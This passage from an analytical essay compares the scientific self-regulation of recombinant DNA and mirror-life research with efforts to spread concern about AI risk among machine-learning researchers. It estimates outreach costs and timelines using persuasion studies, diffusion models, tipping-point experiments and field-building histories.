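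Two years later the technique was much easier. In June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on nucleic acids in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer reported that he and Stanley Cohen had joined pieces of DNA from different sources and got bacteria to copy them. The chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, set aside time on the last morning to discuss safety. The scientists still there voted by a large majority to write to the National Academy of Sciences, but by only 48 to 42 to publish the letter. It appeared in *Science* that September.

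The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, published a letter about the risks. It asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria, or give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have. The signatories admitted that they had little evidence of actual danger, but there is no well-known case of a scientist breaking the pause.

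About 140 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide how the work could resume. The meeting's full cost is unclear, but the four days took about 560 working days of participants' time, or two and a half years for one person. The historian Luis Campos, interviewed in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human", although it is now regarded as a model of scientific self-government. Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and according to Campos the participants did not start on guidelines until lawyers brought up liability.

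They eventually agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated risk. Riskier work would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. In June 1976, three years after the vote in New Hampshire, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar rules for the research it funded.

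Some scientists thought the restrictions went too far. Watson had signed the 1974 letter but turned against the rules, warning colleagues that the rules were delaying research over dangers nobody could measure, as Zadeh recounts in *The Doomsday Organism*. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, feared that official rules would become too rigid. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, thought the rules were too weak because they barely addressed the long-term effects of moving genes between forms of life that evolution had kept apart. The public had little say at Asilomar, and in the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months.

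### Why the rules loosened

The case for strict rules weakened quickly. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease, who had been scarce at Asilomar, met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could cause an epidemic. They concluded that this was very unlikely because the strain had lost much of its ability to live in the gut. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH then tested one of the original fears by putting DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. The viral DNA was far less infectious in the bacteria than in the virus itself.

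The NIH relaxed its rules in 1978 and several more times over the next few years, until most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA. The stricter precautions could have prevented harm in the first years, but no harm appeared after most of them were dropped, so the danger from these experiments was evidently small.

Commercial interest grew over the same period. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and two years later its scientists and their collaborators made human insulin in bacteria. Companies wanted looser rules, and the new evidence also supported loosening them, so it is hard to say how quickly the NIH would have relaxed the rules for either reason alone.

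### What mirror bacteria might do

Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Known organisms build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Evolution could not produce one from existing life because all the parts would have to change at once, but scientists might eventually be able to build one.

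Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, set out how such a bacterium could cause harm:

1. It could feed on nutrients that have no handedness. Ordinary *E. coli* already grows well on these in the laboratory.
2. Immune systems detect bacteria with receptors that fit their molecules, and the receptors would fit mirror versions poorly. In experiments, mirror proteins have not reliably triggered antibodies.
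3. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it.
4. It might therefore spread through soil and water and repeatedly infect people, animals and plants.

Inherited diseases give some idea of how serious the second step could be. James Smith, a co-author of the paper, told 80,000 Hours that one disorder disables part of the same detection system, and that about 30% of patients with it die before age two.

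### How the concern grew before publication

Chemists at Purdue University had pointed out much of this in 1992, after another team made the first mirror-image protein. Few people took the warning seriously, because building a whole mirror organism seemed remote. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists, but no immunologists, met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the National Science Foundation, and they chose mirror bacteria. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who was there, told Ornes that "everybody" thought the idea was cool.

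A team that included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, won grants that year to work towards a mirror cell. Zadeh puts the total at around $4 million, while McCarty and Moorhouse put it at $3 million in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

Also in 2019, Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biological dangers, including mirror life. Ornes reports that one of the funder's staff had suggested the subject, but according to The New York Times (2024), Esvelt took the worry to Open Philanthropy. Either way, the alarm depended on a donor that also funds much of the work on AI safety.

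In February 2022 Esvelt described the danger over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake in his reasoning. Relman could not find one, and neither could the ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he then asked. By late 2023 Relman, the Nobel-winning chemist Jack Szostak, Adamala and others were inviting experts to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

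Several of the scientists changed their minds when they reached the part of the argument they knew best. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. Then he realised that the earlier steps, in which immune cells detect an invader, might fail. Glass began to feel ill as Relman and James Wagstaff of Open Philanthropy took him through the arguments in early 2024. He realised that much of his work over the previous 20 years could have been helping to make a catastrophe possible.

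No accident or demonstration had occurred, so this is clearly an exception to Shah's expectation that a warning shot or an excellent paper would come first. It also differed greatly from the outreach that Gates and Hobbhahn tried. The biologists spent weeks searching the literature for reasons to reject the claim, and each could check at least one step against established knowledge. Outside specialists had found good reasons to worry less about recombinant DNA in the 1970s but found reasons to worry more about mirror life, which suggests that consulting them tested the concerns rather than just collecting endorsements.

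The organisers still had some influence over the result. People who found the argument weak had less reason to join a working group about it, and Open Philanthropy helped choose whom to invite.

### The warning of December 2024

Glass and Szostak led the working group that wrote the paper. Smith recalls the group's members, who included Nobel laureates, arguing over the wording in a shared document. Before publication, they briefed the White House, the United Nations and the governments of Britain and Singapore, and reached the Chinese government indirectly.

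*Science* published the paper on 12 December 2024, alongside a 299-page technical report. The Venter Institute (JCVI) counted 38 authors in nine countries. According to Zadeh, 16 belonged to national academies and two were Nobel laureates. The authors wrote that most of them "were initially skeptical", and that the group included people who had long hoped to make mirror bacteria. Adamala was one of those people, and she and her colleagues abandoned their work on mirror cells.

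The paper recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless there was compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. It also called for preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. But it asked for no new limits on smaller mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs, or on most research into synthetic cells. Biologists could therefore support the ban without giving up much of their current work.

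The campaign seems to have cost little. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that Smith directs, now coordinates it with money from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and others. The Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* records a 2024 grant of $30,000, and Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* also lists the fund. The total cost is not public, but Smith estimated in 2025 that about ten people worldwide worked full-time on the danger.

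### Who has accepted it

In February 2025, at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, scientists drew up a statement against creating mirror life. By April, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for rules to prevent it. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* lists further meetings that year in Paris and Manchester, as well as a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The US National Academies held a workshop at the request of Smith's fund, and many of the scientists involved planned to meet in Singapore in September 2026.

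| Body | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | 2025 | favoured preventing mirror life, according to Smith |
| Germany's biological safety commission | September 2025 | endorsed the recommendations in *Science* |
| UNESCO's bioethics committee | 2025 | recommended a precautionary global moratorium on mirror cells |
| UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers | March 2026 | called for clear red lines |

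These positions are influential but not binding. Funders have more direct power over research, and several, including Sloan, have said they will not fund work that leads to a mirror microbe. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no group is known to be trying to make one. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, two microbiologists who did not sign the *Science* paper, assessed mirror organisms using a framework they had developed for risky experiments on infectious agents. They concluded in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026) that the risks currently far outweigh the benefits.

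Nobody appears to have surveyed biologists in general, and the little evidence there is suggests that most have not thought about the subject. In October 2025 Zadeh attended a session on mirror life at a large synthetic biology event in Paris, where the chair polled the audience. About a third had read about mirror life extensively, but most had heard the term only briefly or not at all. The event attracts many students, but this audience had come to hear about mirror life, ten months after the paper. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still introduced the basic science for officials who might be new to it.

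Synthetic biology would therefore probably fail the second question in Shah's test. This failure matters less than it would in machine learning, because very few people have the skills to build a mirror cell and funders can refuse to support them.

### The scientists who disagree

Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, doubts that a mirror organism would thrive outside a laboratory. It would have to compete with natural organisms and could not use most of their food. Sebastian Oehm, one of the paper's authors, agrees that mirror bacteria would grow more slowly, but thinks they would also die less often. If bacteria divide at rate *b* and die at rate *d*, a population of *N*₀ grows after time *t* to

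*N* = *N*₀ × e^((*b* − *d*)*t*)

Even if mirror bacteria had a low birth rate *b*, their population would grow if their death rate *d* were lower still. The dispute is therefore about whether *b* would exceed *d* in real soil, seawater and blood, which nobody has measured.

Other critics point out that some cell-surface sugars already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system can recognise both. Alexander Titus, a computational biologist who served on a US commission on biotechnology, calls mirror life a distraction from existing biological threats.

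Biologists can test some of these objections without building anything dangerous. A mirror bacterium in a normal environment should behave just like a normal bacterium in a mirror environment, so they can expose ordinary bacteria to mirror compounds instead. Smith says such compounds are toxic at high concentrations, but not at the levels typical of blood or the wider environment. AI researchers have no equally exact substitute for testing a system more capable than any that exists.

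Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China has objected most strongly to broad restrictions. Zhu has worked for a decade towards a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, because it could produce new drugs more efficiently. Adamala would stop research before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, since she thinks the steps from there to a mirror cell would be fairly simple. Zhu sees a large gap between making mirror molecules and making life. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports that speakers at a symposium in Japan on synthesising mirror life discussed its potential benefits and economic value as well as its risks. This is hard to reconcile with Smith's view that no well-meaning scientist would now go ahead.

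Most participants in the debate can agree not to take the last step toward mirror life, which experts usually place 10 to 30 years away. They disagree about the mirror ribosome, which somebody might want to build soon. A commenter at Ought made the same point about superintelligent AI, saying that researchers can easily accept a condition that applies only later.

### Why these alarms spread quickly

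Four conditions helped in both cases, and machine learning meets them only in part.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror life, 2024 | Machine learning, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few laboratories could do the work | a small but growing number | none yet, with a few making components | a handful of companies build the most capable systems |
| Little money was at stake | no industry yet | a few million dollars in grants | the main business of several large companies |
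| The harm had a specific mechanism | cancer genes in gut bacteria | bacteria that immune systems cannot detect | some steps observed, the route to catastrophe disputed |
| Would-be builders gave the warning | yes, and they paused | yes, and they stopped | yes, but most are still building |

The first condition holds better for AI than the size of the field suggests, because only a few organisations can train the leading systems. But Berg could postpone his experiment by himself, while a researcher who refuses to work on a new model at a company with thousands of employees will probably not delay it much.

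The largest difference between these cases and AI is money. Adamala could drop mirror cells and carry on with other synthetic biology, whereas an AI company that stopped developing more capable systems would give up its main product. Smith considers the benefits of mirror life minor but thinks those of AI could be enormous. The biologists agreed to both restrictions before an industry had formed around the work, whereas AI already has one.

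Research on dangerous viruses suggests that scientists may continue work they already depend on even when a funder tries to pause it. For three years, until 2017, the NIH withheld funding from some experiments that could make influenza and coronaviruses more dangerous. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London, told Zadeh that many papers came out as soon as the ban ended, as if work had "continued in the background".

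A warning that describes a specific mechanism is easier to believe and to refute. The fear about recombinant DNA was precise enough for Rowe and Martin to test in mice. AI researchers can also test for particular behaviours, but a reassuring result would not settle the larger question, because worried researchers could reply that a more capable system might behave differently.

The people who build machine learning systems have issued plenty of warnings, including letters signed by senior company scientists. The biologists were probably more persuasive because they gave up their own projects. Coxon, who left the industry when he spoke out, is closer to their example than an executive who signs a statement and keeps training larger models.

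These two cases attract attention because they moved fast, so they cannot show how often such alarms succeed. The 1992 warning failed even though the Purdue chemists had described the basic danger. Few laboratories could make mirror molecules then, and hardly any money was involved. Thirty years later the technology looked achievable, a donor was paying someone to examine the risk, and the scientists who wanted to build mirror cells were willing to help. Machine learning already has the first two advantages, but it would have the third only if more of its builders stopped building.

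## Estimating the hours, money and years needed

Machine learning has far more researchers than the study of mirror life, and a budget for persuading them has to start from guesses. We could add up the cost of individual conversations, model how concern spreads between colleagues, or look at what it cost to build other fields. The totals are illustrations rather than forecasts because the inputs are so uncertain.

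### One conversation at a time

Suppose each conversation takes 4 hours of staff time, including finding the researcher, preparing and following up. An employee who works 1,600 hours and costs $150,000 a year could then hold 400 conversations a year at $375 each. Reaching Shah's 2,000 leading researchers would take 5 person-years and $750,000. Reaching all of the roughly 165,000 authors O'Donovan and colleagues counted would take about 410 person-years and $62 million, around half of what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024.

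Not everyone who has the conversation will be persuaded. If a share *s* of conversations produces lasting concern, then raising the concerned share of *N* researchers from *a* to *b* takes

conversations = *N* × (*b* − *a*) ÷ *s*

Gates's follow-up suggests a range for *s*, from 15%, the share who reported a new action, to an upper bound of 51%, the share who reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. The table assumes that 5% of researchers are already concerned and that the goal is 50%.

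| Share of conversations that persuade | Conversations with the 2,000 | Cost for the 2,000 | Cost for all authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,800 | $0.7 million | $56 million |
| 15% | 6,000 | $2.3 million | $190 million |
| 5% | 18,000 | $6.8 million | $560 million |

The lower two rows assume that staff go back to people they failed to persuade, up to about 4 times when *s* is 15% and 13 times when it is 5%, and that each attempt works as well as the first. The second assumption is generous, because the people left after each round are the hardest to persuade. If each researcher agrees to only one conversation, *s* has to be at least 47% to produce a majority.

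### What such conversations have cost

Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that offered calls about AI safety to experienced ML professionals. In a funding request, Arkose estimated that a year's work would cost $300,000 and cover at least 300 calls, at about $1,000 each, nearly three times the $375 assumed above. The actual cost may have been higher. A $683,000 grant in mid-2023 was supposed to last until May or June 2025, and Arkose had spoken to 311 professionals by the end of June 2025, according to *Arkose is Closing*. If it spent the whole grant, the cost was about $2,200 per professional, although the money also paid for a website and setup.

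A bigger operation might cost less per call. Arkose thought a dedicated specialist could raise the number of calls to as many as 800 a year, and that Arkose could usefully spend at most about $383,000. At those figures, each call would cost about $480.

Few people wanted to talk, so money was not the only constraint. Arkose emailed between 200 and 500 ML professionals a week, and 2.3% responded. At that rate, emailing each of Shah's 2,000 once would bring 46 responses, and emailing every author once would bring about 3,800. The rate fell from 2.9% to 1.7% after a change of director. Arkose attributed the drop partly to having already contacted its most promising leads. Paying people might help, as it probably did for AI Impacts, though AI Impacts was only asking them to fill in a survey.

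Of those who gave feedback right after their first call, 78% said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% gave feedback, so if the call made no difference to anyone else, the share of all participants would be 41%. In earlier feedback, people most often estimated that the call had saved them one to three months, which suggests that many were already on their way into the field. Arkose closed because it could not raise more money. Funders rarely explained why they declined, but Arkose's staff guessed that funders feared poor outreach would put senior researchers off.

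### Forgetting and newcomers

Even if outreach produced a majority, some people would lose their concern and others would join the field without it. If a share *d* of concerned researchers lose their concern each year, and unconcerned newcomers equal to a share *g* of the field arrive, keeping concern at 50% takes

conversations per year = *N* × (*d* + *g*) ÷ 2*s*

Attendance at NeurIPS grew by about 21% a year between 2015 and 2025, so 20% is a reasonable value for *g*. With *d* at 10% and *s* at 15%, the organisers would need to hold as many conversations each year as there are people in the field, so the $62 million for reaching every author would become an annual cost.

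A value of 10% for forgetting may be optimistic. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed politics with an AI system for an average of nine minutes, and between 36% and 42% of the effect on their opinions remained a month later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), human persuaders initially moved opinion by 7.3 percentage points, but after a median of ten months only 0.4 points remained, too little to distinguish from zero. Gates's figures already exclude anything the interviewees had forgotten within five to six months, but Gates's study, unlike the political experiments, had no control group. An hour spent discussing one's own profession may also have a more lasting effect than a few minutes on a political issue.

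AI systems could make the conversations very cheap. In the 2026 experiments, AI moved opinion by 12.9 points at first and 1.9 after ten months, more than the human persuaders did both times. Researchers would still have to agree to the conversation. Velez (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that one openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of subtle persuasion through a chatbot shifted them by only 0.034. Covert persuasion would be a bad way to win over scientists in any case, and this experiment suggests it would barely work.

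### How fast concern might spread between colleagues

The cost falls sharply if researchers persuade each other. The simplest model assumes that concern spreads when concerned and unconcerned people meet, so it grows fastest when the field is evenly divided. If *x* is the concerned share and *r* is the growth rate, then

d*x*/d*t* = *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*)

This produces an S-shaped logistic curve. The time it takes to go from *x*₀ to *x*₁ is

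*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*x*₁(1 − *x*₀) ÷ (*x*₀(1 − *x*₁))]

Going from 5% to 50% takes ln 19 ÷ *r* years, where *r* is the annual growth rate. Since ln 19 is about 2.94, this takes about 10 years if *r* is 0.3 and 5 years if it is 0.6. In this formula, the time doesn't depend on the number of people in the field. Outreach can shorten it by raising the starting percentage. If *r* is 0.3, starting at 10% instead of 5% saves about two and a half years.

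Past changes in opinion give some idea of realistic growth rates. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017), a study for Open Philanthropy, cites Gallup polls on whether the US government should pay more attention to pollution. The other rows use the surveys of climate scientists, meteorologists and ML researchers cited in earlier sections.

| Opinion | Change | Growth rate per year | Years from 5% to 50% at that rate |
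|---|---|---|---|
| Americans: reducing pollution needs more government attention | 17% to 53%, 1965–70 | 0.34 | 9 |
| Climate scientists: people are the main cause of climate change | 40% to 84%, 1996–2008 | 0.17 | 17 |
| ML researchers: safety research needs more priority | 49% to 70%, 2016–23 | 0.13 | 23 |
| Meteorologists and geophysicists: evidence substantiates human-induced warming | 41% to 74%, 1991–2007 | 0.09 | 33 |

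Two surveys are enough to calculate a rate but not to show that opinion followed this curve. The model leaves out new evidence and news coverage, which probably caused much of the change. The rate can also be zero or negative, as it was for some of the AI Impacts answers between 2022 and 2023.

### The spread of Feynman diagrams

In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2006) fitted models like this to the use of Feynman diagrams. These drawings, which Richard Feynman and Freeman Dyson introduced in the late 1940s, help physicists organise calculations about particles. The team went through each country's main physics journal page by page and counted the authors who used the diagrams, from 1949 to 1954 in the United States and Japan and from 1952 to 1959 in the Soviet Union.

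Their simplest model comes from the study of epidemics:

d*I*/d*t* = *β* × *S* × *I* ÷ *N* − *c* × *I*

Here *I* is the number of adopters, *S* the number of people who might still adopt the idea, and *N* the size of the whole community. The adoption rate is *β*, and *c* is the rate at which adopters lose interest or leave. If nobody joins, leaves or loses interest, this is the logistic model with *r* equal to *β*. The best-fitting adoption rates were about 0.5 a year in the United States, 1.3 in the Soviet Union and 2.0 in Japan. At those rates, the logistic model takes a field from 5% to 50% adoption in 1.5 to 5.5 years.

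Concern about AI will probably spread more slowly than Feynman diagrams did among physicists. The diagrams let physicists do calculations they couldn't do before, so learning the method helped their careers. Concern about AI offers most researchers no such reward. Over 80% of the diagrams' early adopters were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and almost all had dealt repeatedly with other users before trying the method. Bettencourt and colleagues knew of only one case in which physicists had learned enough from articles or textbooks alone. If concern about AI spreads in a similar way, one worried colleague nearby may do more to spread it than several calls from strangers.

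The team's most detailed model added people who were still learning the method and people who had rejected it. The influential Soviet physicist Lev Landau, for example, blocked discussion of the diagrams in his seminar and told a student it would be "immoral" to chase such fashions. In a model like this, sceptics slow an idea by leaving fewer people to persuade. If *β* is 0.3 a year and *c* is 0.1, the number of adopters starts to fall once less than a third of the community is still open to the idea. Clumsy outreach that turned undecided researchers into firm sceptics could therefore do lasting harm.

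This model fitted the data best, but it fitted about equally well whether adopters of the diagrams or sceptics eventually prevailed. Bettencourt and colleagues had to use their knowledge of what happened later to choose between the two outcomes. A few years of data on concern about AI would likewise not show whether most researchers will ever share that concern.

### Can a committed minority tip the field?

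Some models predict a sudden shift once a determined minority is large enough. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) simulates a population in which each person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a random speaker voices one of their opinions to a random listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both keep only that opinion. Otherwise the listener adds it. Everyone begins with B except a committed group that always holds only A.

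When the committed group exceeds about 10% of the population, everyone else soon adopts A, and the time this takes grows only with the logarithm of population size. Below 10%, the time grows exponentially with population size, so in a large population the change effectively never happens.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, randomly paired members of a group tried to give the same name to a picture of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. After a group settled on a name, the researchers introduced confederates who always used a different one.

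In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% switched. In one pair of groups, one extra confederate was enough to change the result. Since the largest minority that failed was 21%, the threshold in this experiment lay between 21% and 25%.

A 25% threshold in machine learning would mean 500 of Shah's 2,000 researchers, or about 41,000 of the wider group. If organisers started from 5% and persuaded 15% of the people they spoke to, they could reach 500 with about 2,700 conversations, for $1 million. But Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value, and other models give very different thresholds. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a review, reports thresholds between 10% and 40%, depending on how committed individuals are. *Group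 interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) models people talking in groups as well as pairs, and finds that one person can sometimes overturn a convention among hundreds. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes thresholds as sensitive to who talks to whom and how much they remember.

There are better reasons to doubt that the result applies to beliefs about danger. No name for a face is more correct than another, and the participants earned money only by agreeing. A researcher who thinks the argument for AI risk is wrong gains little by accepting it because colleagues do. Xie and colleagues say their model suits opinions that people can change with little sacrifice, but a researcher who takes AI risk seriously may have to give up a project or a job. Neither study included a group committed to the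 opposing view, whereas machine learning has many confident sceptics.

The surveys also count against a simple threshold. In 2023, more than two-fifths of surveyed ML researchers gave human extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. If that belief were enough to tip a field, machine learning should have tipped already. Most of these researchers are not committed as the models define it, because they don't argue for their view at every opportunity.

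The naming experiment may be a better guide to what researchers will say in public. Raising extinction in a seminar or signing a letter, like using a name, is easier when others do it too. A quarter of a department could perhaps make it normal to discuss the danger, even if the rest were still unconvinced.

### Growing the number of specialists

Another route is to hire safety specialists until every department and company team has one. At 21% a year, the growth rate in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the 600 technical staff of 2025 would become 10,000 in

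ln(10,000 ÷ 600) ÷ ln 1.21 ≈ 15 years

At 21% growth a year, the number of AI safety specialists would take about 15 years to rise from 600 to 10,000. At 30%, it would take 11 years. If each person cost $150,000 a year, annual spending would rise from $90 million to $1.5 billion and total about $7 billion over the 15 years. Machine learning as a whole has been growing about as fast, so if that continued, specialists would still make up less than 1% of the field around 2040. McAleese compares the specialists with the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider, which each had roughly 3,000 researchers, and thinks a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. At 21% a year, the number of specialists would reach 3,000 in between eight and nine years. That might be enough to improve the safety of AI systems without changing what most other researchers believe.

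Some fields have gained influence for far less money. Muehlhauser's most detailed case is bioethics, which private and public funders supported with perhaps $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did. Scandals and new technologies such as heart transplants had created a demand for ethical advice, and the American Medical Association had largely left the subject alone. Theologians and philosophers took it over, and courts and government commissions then relied on them. Many doctors resented this, so bioethics is a poor guide to the cost of persuading a profession's own members.

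Between 1985 and 1989, foundations gave at least $4.45 million to law and economics, which applies economic analysis to legal questions, and helped establish the subject at leading American law schools. Scholars at the University of Chicago had been developing it since the 1940s, so the money came late in its development. Henry Manne, its main organiser, also ran economics seminars for judges, and by 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended one. The John A. Hartford Foundation had spent $451 million by 2012 on building up geriatrics, the medical care of old people, in the United States. That is about a hundred times as much as the law and economics grants, so we can't use these cases to set a standard cost for building a field.

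Muehlhauser concludes that obvious methods such as workshops, fellowships and research centres often work. But he studied most of the cases quickly and chose them partly because good histories were available, which probably skewed his sample towards successes. Two of the failures he studied are cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build objects atom by atom. Advocates of both sought public attention before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, who then shut them out. Muehlhauser is very unsure how much this mattered, since both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful.

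Muehlhauser also thinks free-market economics owed much of its success to rich backers who stood to gain from it. People concerned about AI risk are asking some of the world's richest companies to accept delays. In that respect their cause is more like environmentalism, which grew quickly in the 1960s although its aims often conflicted with those of big business. He attributes that growth more to ordinary supporters and luck than to any funder's strategy.

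### A combined estimate

The cheapest plausible plan is to persuade a small number of researchers directly and rely on them to persuade others. In the scenarios below, outreach raises the share of researchers who are concerned from 5% to 10%, and the logistic model then gives the time to reach 50%.

| | Optimistic | Middle | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations that persuade | 50% | 15% | 5% |
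| Cost per conversation | $375 | $1,000 | $2,200 |
| Growth rate per year | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Cost for 2,000 leading researchers | $75,000 | $0.7 million | $4.4 million |
| Cost for all authors | $6 million | $55 million | $360 million |
| Further years to reach 50% | 4 | 7 | 22 |

The middle column is not a best estimate, because its growth rate is higher than any in the surveys of scientists above and it ignores forgetting and newcomers. For leading researchers, the cost varies by a factor of nearly 60, but even the highest figure is small compared with existing safety funding. The time needed is a bigger problem, because it depends almost entirely on a growth rate that nobody knows how to achieve by spending money. If *r* is zero, concern stays at 10%, however little the first conversations cost.

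### Is persuasion cheap but untried?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued that persuasion may be easier than people assume, writing that "convincing people doesn't seem that hard" (Grace, 2022). Grace had rarely had trouble discussing the danger with strangers, and thought most people had never heard the arguments. In Grace's view, the task looks harder than it is because the firmest sceptics are concentrated in intellectual circles close to the people who worry about AI. Grace also guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories might be enough for a decent slowdown, but admitted having little evidence.

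If Grace is right about the ten leaders, the budget hardly matters, because even 1,000 hours of staff time for each of them would cost less than $1 million. Three such leaders signed the statement on extinction only five months after the essay appeared, but their companies went on to train more capable models. Some of them supported a slower pace in 2026, which is closer to what Grace hoped for, but that support came more than three years later and after serious security incidents.

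The opposing view is that researchers and companies respond to incentives and evidence, which outreach cannot supply. Hobbhahn's doctoral students fit the point about incentives. The sceptical forecasters fit the point about evidence, since eight weeks of debate barely changed their views. If people like those forecasters are waiting for evidence, the relevant cost is that of research, which in climate science ran to billions of dollars.

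Grace replies to the argument from incentives that people often give up valuable technologies for safety or ethical reasons, as with human cloning and much of nuclear power. Grace also argues that fear of catastrophe can change the incentives, and illustrates this with a game. Two players each decide whether to build advanced AI, and a player who builds it loses 1. If either player builds, there is a probability *p* that everything is destroyed and each player loses 10. If everyone survives and only one player has built, that player takes 10 from the other. Grace sets *p* at 50%, in which case each player does best by copying the other.

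Varying *p* in the game shows what persuasion would have to achieve. If the other player holds back, building is worth 9 − 20*p*, so it is worthwhile whenever *p* is below 45%. A player who accepted the median ML researcher's estimate of 5% would build. Grace stresses that the payoffs are invented, and extinction is surely worse than ten times the cost of research. If extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, building alone stops being worthwhile once *p* exceeds about 1%.

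But if the other player is already building, building is the better choice at any *p* below 90%, no matter how bad extinction would be, because in this game a second builder adds no danger. In reality a second builder probably does add danger, by speeding up the race and leaving less time for safety work. Still, the game helps explain how a company's leaders could sincerely believe the warnings and keep building. To stop, they would need some assurance that their rivals were stopping too, which a larger outreach budget would not provide.
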